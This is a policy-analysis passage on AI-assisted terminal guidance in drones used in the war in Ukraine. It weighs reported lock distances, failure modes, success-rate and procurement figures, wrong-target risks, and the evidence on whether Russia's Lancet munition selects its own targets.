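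The two accounts are consistent, but Okunev also reports a deputy commander's claim that the Hornet handles detection, terminal guidance and impact "in fully automated modes". The officer may have meant that each function is automatic once the operator has confirmed the target. If he meant that the drone can go from detection to impact without confirmation, it would be an autonomous weapon in that mode.

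Software that proposes targets changes the pilot's job, even when the pilot must confirm them. With a patch tracker, the pilot has to find the vehicle, which usually means looking at the road around it. With software that suggests targets, the pilot could accept one after a glance at a labelled box, the kind of unexamined approval Boulanin and colleagues warned about. The Omega crew described days of launching almost without a break, and Okunev writes of "free hunt" patrols along Russian supply roads. That pace could encourage quick confirmations, though Okunev does not report how long the operators looked at each vehicle.

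The labels may also be of limited use, because a label such as "minivan" doesn't help the pilot decide whether the people inside are soldiers. CSIS lists infantry, civilian cars, minivans, tanks and artillery as target types that ZIR, a Ukrainian kit that combines recognition with target lock, can identify. It makes sense to train the software on civilian vehicles because both armies drive them.

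### How far away the pilot decides

Reported lock distances run from 300 metres to two kilometres, partly because the figures measure different things.

| System | Reported distance | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFL-1 | 400 to 500 m | The last stretch of flight, which the software steers | UAS Vision |
| Hornet | 300 to 500 m on average | The distance at which its cameras allow a lock | Shumlianskyi |
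| ZIR | 1 km | The distance at which the software detects a target and locks on | CSIS |
| Ukrainian recognition software in general | 300 m in earlier versions, about 1 km in combat by March 2025, up to 2 km in good conditions | The distance at which the software recognises a target | CSIS |

The figures for TFL-1 and ZIR appear to come from their makers, and the sources don't describe the tests behind them. The general range in the last row comes from a study based on interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials. It is plausible as a trend but is little help in predicting how a particular drone will perform in fog.

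Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers, which CSIS says cover a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres. A pilot who locks on at 400 or 500 metres does so just outside that radius, while the video is still intact. Locking on at 300 metres would leave almost no margin. Larger jammers reach much further, so developers have a reason to keep extending the lock-on range.

Extending it also means the pilot decides from farther away, when the picture shows less detail. Suppose a camera has a 90-degree field of view and produces an image 720 pixels wide. At 500 metres, the image covers a strip about a kilometre wide. A seven-metre lorry seen from the side spans about five pixels, and a person standing next to it takes up less than one. At 100 metres, the lorry spans about 25 pixels.

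These numbers are illustrative, and a narrower lens would give a better view. Enlarging part of an analogue picture, as in The Fourth Law's demonstration, makes it easier to look at but adds no detail. So at long range the pilot may have to rely on a scout drone to know what the marked object is and who is near it. A longer range also lengthens the part of the flight that the pilot might be unable to stop.

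### How a lock fails

The most obvious problem is losing sight of the target. A vehicle may pass behind trees or through deep shadow, and the stored description then briefly matches nothing well. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that handling shadows and treelines, which can disguise the pixels a simpler tracker follows, is among the biggest improvements in his company's software. FLIR's *Mission‑Autonomous Pixel Lock for FPV Drones*, a page from a camera manufacturer, similarly distinguishes basic systems that match contrast or a stored template from advanced ones that keep a target's identity and recover it after an obstruction. Both companies have products to sell, but they agree on how basic trackers fail.

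The camera image may also be too poor for the drone to follow its target. At a test in western Ukraine, light rain blurred the camera of a small attack drone that was using reference pictures to find a parked car. The Kyiv Independent reports that the drone flew off course for about 20 minutes before correcting itself, while the operators left the controls alone. Finding the car was a longer and harder task than holding a lock for the last few hundred metres, but an FPV drone seconds from impact would have far less time to recover.

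Janes' *Bumblebee V2 UAS incorporates upgrades for air-to-air intercepts* (2026) gives a rare eyewitness account of a lock failing. US Army Rangers were flying the Bumblebee V2 against small drones at Fort Benning, Georgia. On the video feed, the reporter saw a Bumblebee lock onto a target at low altitude and then lose it. An operator explained that the recognition software has more trouble picking out a drone against trees than against blue sky. The test involved aerial targets and a newer version than the V1 that Ukraine received, so it doesn't show how often locks fail in ground attacks. But when a drone dives on a vehicle, the background is nearly always the ground, which is seldom as plain as the sky.

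A tracker can also settle on the wrong object, which may be worse than losing the target. As the drone approaches, a patch that began on the side of a lorry may slide onto the road or a neighbouring vehicle. Software that tracks boundaries should be less prone to this, but if its network has only learned what lorries look like in general, it may struggle to tell one lorry from the next in a convoy. An expert quoted by UNN says that the software steers towards whatever most closely matches the image in its memory. Something in the picture will be the closest match even when the marked object has disappeared. A designer can set a minimum match score below which the software gives up, but a similar vehicle might score well above it.

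The Hornet may be an example. Shumlianskyi writes that the drone sometimes changed targets and attacked infantry, and he infers that Russian mobile fire teams may be on its list of priorities. At least two other explanations are possible: the operator may have redirected the drone, which can carry a satellite terminal, or the tracker may have slipped from a vehicle to the people beside it. Redirection would be an ordinary human decision and slippage would be a malfunction, while Shumlianskyi's reading suggests that the software itself selected one target over another. Public evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct.

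Finally, the drone can miss and hit something the pilot did not choose, even if the tracker follows the correct object all the way. Shumlianskyi mentions reports of Hornets missing because the automatic dive did not allow for small obstacles or the drone could not turn tightly enough.

What a drone does after losing its target matters for human control. FLIR says basic systems fly straight on, whereas its advanced type can break off, replan or try again. At Fort Benning, some of the Bumblebees that missed came back and hit their targets later. The Hornet has a programmable self-destruct mode, but Shumlianskyi does not say whether a lost lock triggers it. CSIS does not report what a VGI-9 drone does when it loses the object the pilot marked. A drone that breaks off after losing its target would partly meet the criterion on ability to abort, but this would not help if the tracker had a firm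 lock on the wrong vehicle.

The reporter at Fort Benning could see the failure because the video link was working. In Ukraine, pilots need target lock most when that link is about to fail. Even the Hornet's satellite connection can drop out during a steep dive, according to El HuffPost. Once the link fails, the square may move off the lorry without the pilot knowing, and the explosion usually destroys any record on board. A crew that logs failed sorties, as Jajcay did, could easily attribute such a miss to jamming.

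This also makes it harder for crews to learn the weapon's weaknesses from experience. UAS Vision repeats a claim that new operators can learn to use TFL-1 in about ten seconds. That may be long enough to learn the controls, but not to learn when the lock is likely to slip. Unless a scout drone films the impact, the crew may not find out that the lock slipped. Even if the footage shows that the drone hit the lorry next to the intended one, the crew may not be able to tell whether the lock slipped or the pilot marked the wrong lorry.

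## How well do the guidance modules work, and how many are in use?

If a crew can't tell whether the lock slipped off the target or the radio link was jammed, any statistics based on its reports will mix up the two. Most published figures for these modules are estimates by people who use or sell them. The best-known figures come from a CSIS study, which reports that autonomous navigation, including last-mile guidance, raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. One or two drones can then often do what used to take eight or nine.

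CSIS got these figures from dozens of interviews, not from trials. It says that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed the figures were correct. Their agreement is some evidence, but they may all have been repeating one estimate, and some of them sell drones or modules. The study does not define success or give the number of flights the percentages are based on.

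If every drone has the same chance *p* of success, and one failure has no bearing on the next attempt, a crew needs 1/*p* drones per hit on average:

$$\frac{1}{0.15} \approx 6.7 \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{0.75} \approx 1.3$$

Eight or nine drones per target corresponds to a success rate of 11 to 13 percent, so CSIS's two claims roughly agree. The study sums up the gain as "three to four times", which is cautious, since its ranges imply a gain of between 3.5 times (20 percent to 70) and eight times (10 percent to 80).

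In practice, successive failures are often related. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack on warehouses near Borysivka, a village on the Russian border, where Russian jammers had stopped a pilot's two earlier attempts with ordinary quadcopters. Further attempts with ordinary drones would probably have failed for the same reason. A Bumblebee then lost its link during the dive but still hit the building. The average gain understates the value of guidance under such jamming, though guidance may be much less valuable where nobody is jamming.

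### What the percentages leave out

The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. According to CSIS, small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed on 10 to 15 percent of missions, but highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. A 70 to 80 percent success rate with the modules is only 1.4 to 2.7 times as high as theirs. If the first modules went to the best crews, some of the reported improvement is due to the crews' skill.

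Jajcay's records are another reason to be cautious about CSIS's estimate. Jamming and interference together brought down about 37 percent of his team's sorties. If a module had saved all of those drones and each had hit its target, the team's success rate would have risen by about 37 percentage points, but CSIS's midpoints are 60 points apart. One team's losses can't disprove a national estimate, but resistance to jamming alone probably doesn't explain a jump that large. Better aim, easier targets or a different way of counting would have to explain the rest.

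CSIS does not specify whether its success rate is per launch or per lock, and the difference could be large. If a unit launches 100 drones, 60 get close enough for the pilot to lock on, and 45 hit, the success rate is 45 percent per launch but 75 percent per lock.

A Ukrainian manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War in June 2025 described this kind of early loss. He had been testing such drones for almost two years and said that crews struggled to get quadcopters within range of a target at all. He called the technology "raw" and said it worked "mediocrely" on the small drones used along the front, though terminal guidance normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones. The quadcopters also had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres. CSIS had put the average recognition distance in combat at 1,000 metres.

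Both accounts could be accurate for different equipment. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard says that detection becomes much less reliable when a target is only a few pixels across, so a better camera could account for much of the difference. But others besides the institute's manufacturer have reported problems. Technicians working with AI-enhanced weapons told the New York Times that these tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Reuters' November 2025 report, which includes the pilot who credited guidance with a 20-kilometre strike, also quotes people in the industry who say the software often still needs improvement.

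The pilot's story is good evidence that guidance can make a difference in a particular attack, but it doesn't show how often that happens. The evidence as a whole suggests that guidance helps considerably against jamming, though nobody has published a measurement of how much.

### The makers' numbers

The Fourth Law says its TFL-1 module makes strikes two to four times as effective for about 10 percent more money. Defence Matters, which reported the claim when the drone maker Vyriy adopted the module, noted that nobody had published independent test data. An earlier company release, covered by Litnarovych for UNITED24 Media, had promised strikes two to five times as effective for 10 to 20 percent more. The later figures also appear in Smith (2026), in *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone*, and in RazomUA's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*, about a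 night-vision model. These articles concern different drones, but they all repeat the company's own claim, so they don't corroborate it.

In Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025), the commander of the 58th Brigade calls TFL-1 "a truly effective system". This is the best-known endorsement, but it includes no figures. The pilot in Reuters' report appears to serve in the same brigade, so the two testimonials may reflect one unit's experience.

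RBC-Ukraine, citing *Le Monde*, reports a small test in which the first ten launches with TFL-1 all hit their targets. A module with a true hit rate of 74 percent would produce ten hits in a row about one time in 20, so the result is consistent with both CSIS's range and a much higher hit rate. It is little evidence of how the module performs in fog, in traffic or against a target among trees.

NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company that makes a guidance module called Underdog, let a New York Times reporter watch a test in western Ukraine. A driver took a black SUV along field roads while a pilot repeatedly locked an unarmed drone onto it, let the software control the dive, and took back control just before impact. For half an hour, no manoeuvre shook the drone off. The reporter noted that the conditions were easy: daylight, low speeds, a clear line of sight, and only one vehicle. The test fairly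 demonstrated pursuit, but it did not test discrimination because the software never had to tell the SUV from another car.

The Bumblebee's manufacturer says in a pamphlet that the drone had made more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, and pilots told the New York Times they had flown thousands more since. The pamphlet also claims a direct-hit rate of over 70 percent, according to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site. Even a hit may not achieve a military result. At Borysivka, for example, the Bumblebee struck an outside wall, and it was unclear whether it harmed any Russian soldiers.

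### Why armies would buy them anyway

Vyriy's drone with TFL-1 cost 18,500 hryvnias (about $448 at the time) in September 2025, according to another article by DroneXL (2026). If the module adds 10 percent to the basic price, the same drone without it would cost about $407. One hit would then require about $2,700 worth of basic drones at a 15 percent success rate, compared with about $600 worth of guided drones at a 75 percent success rate.

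The 10 percent figure may be too low. CSIS prices The Fourth Law's module at $50 to $100, which would add 13 to 29 percent to the price of the basic drone. Even at the top of that range, an army with a 15 percent success rate would break even once the module raised that rate above 20 percent. The module is worth buying even if the maker's claim is badly exaggerated, so large orders are poor evidence for it.

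### How many are in use

In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones. That is about 0.5 percent of the nearly two million drones CSIS uses for comparison, which it describes as "built" in one passage and "contracted" in another. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, cautioned in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* that the 10,000 includes only confirmed cases and that the real total could be much higher.

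She also estimated that the Ukrainian military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025. Breaking Defense took this to mean about a million drones and "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power", but the twelve-fold figure is a miscalculation. If half of a fleet becomes three or four times as likely to hit and the other half stays the same, the fleet makes 2 to 2.5 times as many hits.

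Later counts come mostly from suppliers. The largest known order is for 33,000 guidance kits from Auterion, an American-German company. The Pentagon bought them for Ukraine under a $50 million contract, according to VietTimes' *Mỹ-Đức cung cấp 33.000 "bộ não AI"*. That is about $1,500 a kit, many times the price of a TFL-1, though the contract may cover more than hardware.

| System | Number | What it counts | Reported by |
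|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian AI-enhanced drones | 10,000 | Purchases begun in 2024 | CSIS |
| Underdog modules | Over 50,000 | Modules supplied to frontline units by the end of 2025 | The New York Times |
| Auterion kits | 33,000 | Kits ordered, for delivery by the end of 2025 | VietTimes |
| TFL-1 | "Dozens" | Ukrainian units using it by July 2026 | DroneXL |
| Russian swarm drone | 30 to 50 a day | Reported launches in spring 2025, in groups of two to six | Institute for the Study of War |

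These numbers can't be added together because they variously count modules, orders, units and launches. But they suggest rapid growth after June 2025, when the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side was using AI drones at scale. Rozouvan's 2026 article on the Bumblebee puts the number of first-version drones in Ukraine in the tens of thousands. Even so, the New York Times reported at the end of 2025 that drones under full human control remained far more common and caused most battlefield wounds.

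Several drone totals have been published for 2026, but not the share of drones fitted with guidance modules. Ukraine's defence procurement agency signed drone contracts worth 333.6 billion hryvnias in the first half of the year, twice as much as a year earlier, with FPV drones the largest group (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone contracts totaling more than UAH 333 billion signed for the military* (2026)). By October, its FPV contracts exceeded the total for all of 2025 by 54 percent, according to UA.News' *In 2026, DOT contracted for 300% more drones than last year* (2026). The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) puts deliveries at almost 3.7 times the previous year's, which is a rise of almost 270 percent, not the 370 percent in its headline. Yegor Firsov, a serviceman and former member of parliament, expects Ukraine to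 produce eight to nine million FPV drones in 2026 (UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026)).

Underdog modules and Auterion kits together total 83,000, about one percent of Firsov's figure. Both numbers are for 2025, and Reuters counted dozens of other systems, so the real share for 2026 could be several times higher. But no public count comes close to half, the share Bondar described.

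Even the totals for Russian drones are second-hand. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, citing military intelligence, said that Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, according to VTC News' *Nga tăng tốc sản xuất máy bay không người lái*. The number of Russian drones with terminal guidance is unknown. Serhiy Beskrestnov says that both armies now have it in working systems (tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju*), but a Ukrainian air force colonel concedes in Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone* that the extent of Russia's use of AI is hard to assess.

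### Hits and wrong targets

Even if all these figures were exact, they would not establish how well people control the drones, because a hit rate counts every failure as a miss, whether the drone falls in a field or strikes a bus.

For *N* launches, let *H* be the number of drones that strike the object the pilot marked and *W* the number that strike some other person, vehicle or building:

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{H}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{wrong-target rate} = \frac{W}{N}$$

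With a hit rate of 75 percent, the other 25 percent of drones miss their intended targets. Some, all or none of those may hit a wrong target, so the wrong-target rate could be anywhere from zero to 25 percent.

Guidance could raise or lower the rate of wrong-target strikes. A jammed drone without guidance often crashes, while a guided one flies on and may hit the wrong target. But a pilot who relies on momentum after losing the picture may hit whatever is in the way, and guidance should prevent some of those accidents. The software may also move the pilot's mark. The pilot in Reuters' report says his system has a memory of motorcycles, cars and other objects, and will adjust to a car if his mark is off. This helps when there is only one car, but if there are several, the software could choose the wrong one.

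Even if the wrong-target rate were known, the risk to bystanders would also depend on how many drones were launched. In an invented example, 100 unguided drones score 15 hits and one wrong strike, while 100 guided drones score 75 hits and five wrong strikes. The guided drones make five times as many wrong strikes per launch, but the same number per target destroyed. If an army uses guidance to destroy the same number of targets with fewer drones, bystanders are no worse off, but if it launches as many drones as before, they face five times as many wrong strikes. At a million launches, a wrong-target rate of one percent would mean 10,000 wrong strikes.

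Small tests can't rule out a rate like that. The TFL-1 trial had ten launches without a wrong strike, which is compatible with a wrong-target rate as high as 26 percent at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one percent would take about 300 launches without a wrong strike, with other vehicles and people present.

No army, manufacturer or research institute appears to have published a wrong-target rate for any of these modules. The available evidence is mostly general warnings. The military analyst Rob Lee says that automatic target recognition on Russian drones makes a significant number of errors (UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026)), but gives no rate. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly failed to detect targets that human pilots could see. The dangerous error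 is labeling something as a target when it isn't one, whereas a missed target only lowers the hit rate.

Merlin Hipp, founder of the German firm Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that his model identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty, and showed pictures of vehicles with a percentage above each. But that percentage is the model's own confidence score. If the scores are well calibrated, one in five objects labelled at 80 percent is misidentified. If they aren't, the error rate could be much higher or lower, and only a test against known objects would show which.

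The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris. Dubow (2026) writes in an opinion piece, *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, that a drone with no link to its operator chose its own targets in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. Such cases show that something can go wrong, but calculating how often it does would require the number of launches.

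A wrong-target rate would also leave out people killed when the drone works as intended. Adevărul reports that a Russian jet-powered drone hit a locomotive in the Odesa region in late September 2026, killing two railway workers. A manufacturer could count that strike as a success, whether a person or software chose the locomotive. To judge the harm, an investigator would need to know what the drone struck, whether it was a lawful target, and who was nearby.

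Some of the data needed for such a count exists. Syrskyi reported more than 304,000 Ukrainian drone missions and about 81,500 targets struck or destroyed in November 2025 (Censor.NET, *At this stage of war, drones account for about 60%*). The ratio, 27 percent, is not a success rate because drones fly many missions without attacking anything. The tally also doesn't count strikes that hit something else. Around 95 percent of Ukrainian drone units have joined ePoints, a scheme that gives them credit towards new equipment for confirmed strikes. Its staff verify battlefield video (*More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026)). Russia's defence ministry also shares data on the combat use of drones with developers, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*.

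Reviewers could check whether a drone hit the object its pilot chose by comparing footage from a scout drone with a record of what the pilot marked. Any analysis of the Ukrainian archive would need to correct for what crews leave out, because crews that earn points for confirmed hits have little reason to submit footage of a drone hitting the wrong target.

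## How does the Lancet measure up?

The makers of the Lancet, Russia's best-known loitering munition, advertise that it can find and strike a target by itself, but its operators in Ukraine appear to fly it mostly by video link. These two descriptions lead to very different grades for human control. Neither the operating manual nor the software is public, so any assessment has to rely on brochures, wreckage, strike videos and official statements.

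### The weapon and its versions

ZALA Aero, a subsidiary of the Russian arms maker Kalashnikov, unveiled the Lancet at a Russian military exhibition in 2019. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) lists the Lancet-3's weight as 12 kilograms, its range as 40 kilometres and its maximum flight time as 40 minutes. Its camera sends live video to the operator, and it can fly without satellite navigation.

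According to Russian state media, special forces first tried the Lancet-3 in Syria. Russia began using it on a large scale in Ukraine in October 2022, mainly in the east and south. Its recorded targets include tanks, artillery, air defence systems and radars, and in November 2022 a Lancet reportedly destroyed a Ukrainian gunboat. The state news agency RIA Novosti has also reported attacks on soldiers in trenches, woods and houses.

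The Lancet usually works in "hunter-killer teams" with reconnaissance drones, according to Best of AI's *It looks like Russia's automated killer drones did not work as planned*, an automated summary of a Forbes article by the journalist David Hambling. Molloy's account of a ZALA scout directing a Lancet onto a gun fits this pattern.

| Version | First shown or reported | Warhead | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|
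| Lancet-1 | 2019 | 1 kg | 30 minutes |
| Lancet-3 | 2019 | 3 kg | 40 minutes |
| Lancet-3M | 2022 | 5 kg | 60 minutes |

The figures come from the maker and from Russian media. Russian reports also describe the Lancet-3M as more manoeuvrable in the final part of an attack. Later software changes are harder to follow because outsiders know of them mostly from what appeared on operators' screens.

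The Lancet's airframe may have changed again. According to Kyiv Post, debris from a drone shot down over Kyiv on 16 March 2026 came from a Lancet. Kyiv is far more than 40 kilometres from Russian-held territory, so either this Lancet had a much longer range or another aircraft carried it part of the way. It is unclear how an operator could have guided it at that distance.

### How Bode and Watts studied it

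The catalogue accompanies the 2023 study by Bode and Watts. They chose three munitions built mainly to attack radars, eight for armoured vehicles (including the Lancet-3), and 13 for people and light vehicles. They favoured weapons that had been used in combat, but also included some that never entered service, because abandoned designs show what developers were trying to build.

Each entry covers the weapon's range, launch method, sensors, warhead, history and targets. A final part covers autonomy under three headings: attack, human control over targeting, and flight. Bode and Watts filled these in from brochures, government releases, press reports, earlier catalogues and social media. Where they could, they turned first to manufacturers and defence ministries, because press reports might be mistaken or planted. A Russian speaker helped with the Russian entries.

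This order of preference filters out some rumours, but it gives a lot of weight to the weapon's sellers. Bode and Watts warn that manufacturers may exaggerate autonomy in their marketing and understate it before the United Nations. They also warn that armies may never use a function the weapon has, and that outsiders seldom know the rules crews operate under. They had neither used these weapons nor seen them tested, and they call their entries indicative.

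All 24 munitions appear to have some automated navigation. Makers advertise most of them as having a human in the loop, and more than half reportedly let the operator call off an attack. At least eight appear to have some form of target recognition. Bode and Watts conclude that the industry widely accepts direct human approval of targets, but the weapons seem to have a "latent capability" to select and strike targets without it.

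They then looked at three wars. The first is Libya, where a UN panel reported in 2021 that forces had used munitions such as the Turkish Kargu-2, programmed to attack without a data link to the operator. The claim takes up one paragraph of a report more than 500 pages long. The head of the Kargu-2's manufacturer replied that its autonomous technology was mostly for navigation. The second is the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, where Harop, Orbiter 1K and SkyStriker munitions were used in combat, and the third is Ukraine.

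Bode and Watts identify three concerns about loitering munitions across the three wars. People may be less certain when and where a strike will happen and who is deciding on it. Armies have used the munitions against people and in towns. The munitions may also have indiscriminate effects over a wide area.

The Lancet-3 entry contains two accounts of how the weapon is controlled. In one, the operator watches live video, can inspect the target before the strike and can fly the drone by hand. In the other, from ZALA, the Lancet-3 is "capable of autonomously locating and striking a given target". The entry also includes an unexplained reference to "combined technology". Hambling, whom Bode and Watts cite, describes this as flying to a holding area and then using the camera to find a target without human guidance. Bode and Watts could not establish which account describes the weapon's use in combat.

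Their lists show how little information they had. The Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2 are the only two munitions for which they found any mention of AI, yet the Lancet-3 is missing from their list of eight with target recognition. A weapon that searches for vehicles by camera has to recognise them somehow, so either the list is incomplete or the advertised search function was never explained well enough to classify.

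### Hunter or guided weapon

The account that gives the Lancet the most autonomy appeared in Fortune (2022) soon after the invasion. In that passage, which Watts and Bode quote, the drone circles a set area until it detects a preselected type of target, then crashes into it. That would make the Lancet an autonomous weapon under both the US and the ICRC definitions.

Officials at Rostec, the state-owned conglomerate that partly owns Kalashnikov, made similar claims. In June 2022 a spokesperson called the drone "highly autonomous", and in November Rostec's chief executive, Sergey Chemezov, said it could conduct reconnaissance and attack autonomously. ZALA, Kalashnikov and Rostec are linked by ownership, so their agreement does not corroborate the claim.

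The "given target" in the advertisement may instead be one that an operator has already chosen, in which case the drone only has to find it again and hit it. Other makers use "autonomous" this way. Elbit Systems, an Israeli company, calls its SkyStriker "fully autonomous" and in the same sentence says that it strikes targets the operator has designated. Michael Horowitz, an expert whom Bode and Watts quote, says that the autonomy of loitering munitions in general often consists of flight corrections on the way to a target that a person identified.

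Gregory Allen, who then directed an AI governance project at CSIS, made the sceptical case in May 2022 in CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*. He focused mainly on the KUB (also written KYB), another ZALA munition, which had fallen on Kyiv that March. Press reports said it could identify targets using AI, a claim Allen traced to two Kalashnikov press releases. One advertised image recognition for industrial and agricultural drones and never mentioned the KUB. The other said that target coordinates were either entered manually or taken from an image supplied by the drone's sensor, which would also be true of a drone whose operator picks the target on a screen.

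Allen had two further reasons for doubt. Recognition software needs many training pictures taken in battlefield-like conditions, and enemy vehicles are hard to photograph in peacetime. Kalashnikov was also promoting the KUB heavily and was unlikely to leave out AI targeting if the drone had it. RAS-NSA, a Canadian research network, agrees that Russian sources describe a drone that flies to a target that a person has chosen. Bode and Watts are less sure, because the operator might instead load pictures of a type of target and let the KUB search for a match.

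The argument from silence does not apply to the Lancet, because its makers openly claimed that it could find targets. Allen acknowledged that Kalashnikov was selling the Lancet as a weapon that could work autonomously or by remote control. He wrote that Russia had used it by remote control in Syria and that observers had not yet confirmed its use in Ukraine. He expected jamming to tempt Russia to turn on the autonomous function, if it worked as advertised. He also expected the war to supply the missing training pictures as NATO equipment arrived at the front.

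### What the wreckage shows

Ukrainian forces captured a Lancet, and an activist, Pavlo Kashchuk, posted photographs of its insides. According to Sundries' *Russian kamikaze drone “Lancet” equipped with NVIDIA Jetson TX2 computer*, the photographs show a Jetson TX2, a small computer that the American company Nvidia designed to run AI on machines such as drones. So despite sanctions, the Lancet had the computing hardware for automatic recognition.

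The Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* goes further and says that the Jetson module enables the drone to seek and track specific objects autonomously. The module makes this possible, but its presence doesn't show that ZALA's software does it. The same module could run a target lock, draw labels on the operator's screen or match the ground to a map. Finding out which of these a particular Lancet can do would require examining its software.

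ZALA's head, Aleksandr Zakharov, rejected the AI label for the Lancet in a television interview in July 2023. According to Israel Noticias, he said the drone works through specific algorithms and decision-making processes. The distinction hardly matters for human control, because an operator who lets a conventional algorithm select the target gives up the same decision as one who lets a neural network do it.

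### What the videos show

In autumn 2023, videos of Lancet operators' screens began to show a box around the target and the words "target locked". The box could follow a moving object. Watts and Bode had described the earlier targeting software as designed mainly for stationary targets, so the ability to follow moving ones looks like a real improvement. Their catalogue doesn't cover it because its sources date from January 2023 or earlier. The Institute for the Study of War calls the Lancet-3 the first Russian drone with machine vision and dates its introduction to mid or late 2023.

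The Institute for the Study of War reports that the lock had glitches in late 2023 and early 2024, including the swerve into a pile of debris. In mid-February 2024, Hambling noticed that about two weeks of new Lancet videos lacked both the box and the message. He concluded that ZALA had released the software too early and then recalled it.

Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't* reports that three specialists found this plausible, even probable. One was Stacie Pettyjohn, who had called the advertised autonomy unverified that month in *Evolution Not Revolution*, a 2024 study from the Washington think tank CNAS. Another, Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, doubted that independent confirmation could exist. Two weeks of selected videos are weak evidence of a recall, and whoever released them could also have hidden the box while the function stayed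 in use.

By 1 March, the display had changed again. SOFX's *Russia’s Lancet Drone May Have Autonomous Targeting Capabilities* (2024) reported that it now showed the type of vehicle instead of only the generic lock message. Any recall may have lasted only a few weeks, or the old display may have disappeared because crews were receiving a new version.

The best public sign that the Lancet has automatic target recognition is the name of a vehicle appearing on the screen in its video. This suggests that the software sorts objects into types, but viewers can't tell from the label whether the operator chose the vehicle before or after the software named it. Breaking Defense notes that video alone can't even show whether the software is steering the drone toward the target in the box or only highlighting it for the operator.

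Published videos are also a poor sample. RUSI's *Spiking The Guns* (2024) quotes a Ukrainian officer who had seen his gun "destroyed" online several times although it survived. Videos that exaggerate the results of strikes can't provide a reliable hit rate, and the number of failed locks their publishers left out is unknown. The Institute for the Study of War says the footage did not show Lancets attacking camouflaged targets, which would have been a harder test for recognition software.

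### What officials have said since

In March 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published new details of the Lancet and a smaller Russian munition, the Scalpel. ArmyInform's *Ukraine’s Military Intelligence Releases Detailed Information on Russian Loitering Munitions* (2026) reports that an operator guides both in real time, but that Russia is trying to add elements of autonomous targeting to the Lancet, partly with Nvidia Jetson modules. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence agency reveals inner components of Russian Lancet and Scalpel drones* (2026) quotes the same agency statement, so the two reports count as one source.

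The agency belongs to one side in the war, but it examines wreckage and has no obvious reason to understate the autonomy of a Russian weapon. It was publicizing the 62 electronic components, most of them foreign, identified in the two drones, and a more autonomous Lancet would have strengthened its case for tighter sanctions. Its statement is therefore good evidence that operators still guided the Lancet in 2026.

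The reference to Russia "attempting" to add autonomy is puzzling, since a target lock had appeared on screens more than two years earlier. The agency may count target lock as operator guidance and reserve "autonomy" for something more ambitious, such as automatic target selection. Or it may think the earlier functions never worked reliably. Neither interpretation supports the claim that the Lancet has a working mode in which it finds and attacks targets by itself.

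American analysts have been similarly cautious. CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia’s Confrontation with the West* (2024) notes that it is often hard to tell whether Russia has used AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine. T2COM (2025), in a paper on what the war means for the US Army, calls Russia's deployment of them "varied, but insufficient".

None of this evidence contradicts Allen's judgement about the spring of 2022. His forecast was partly right, since Russia did add onboard target lock, and probably target recognition, as jamming grew worse. The best-supported reading is that an operator chooses the target and software helps to hit it. The Lancet may be able to circle and search for its own targets, as Fortune described, but no published footage or wreckage appears to confirm that one has selected its own target in combat.

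### The grades

The first column of grades is for an attack in which an operator watches the video and chooses the target, with or without a lock. The second is for the mode Fortune described, in which the Lancet searches an area and strikes without confirmation. Russian crews might not have this mode.

| Criterion | Operator-confirmed attack | Claimed autonomous mode | What would settle the open grades |
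|---|---|---|---|
| Human choice of target | Met | Not met | Nothing open |
| Understanding of the weapon | Not knowable | Not knowable | Training manuals, independent tests or interviews with crews |
| Knowledge of the scene | Met while the link works, partly met after link loss | Not knowable | Complete screen recordings, including failed attacks |
| Limits on area and time | Partly met | Not knowable | Mission-planning software that shows what limits a user can set, and tests of whether the drone obeys them |
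| Limits on target type | Not met | Not knowable | The list of objects the software can attack, and the crews' orders |
| Ability to abort | Partly met while the link works, not knowable after link loss | Not knowable | Tests of cancelling a locked attack, and the programmed response to link loss |
| Accountability | Not knowable | Not knowable | Strike logs, and proof that an authority can act on them |

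*Human choice of target* is the easiest criterion to grade. In an operator-confirmed attack, the Ukrainian agency's statement and the operators' videos are both evidence, independent of the manufacturer's claims, that a person chooses the target. In the claimed mode, the software chooses the target by definition. A slipped lock, which may explain the January 2024 swerve, is a reliability failure and is little evidence of who chose the original target.

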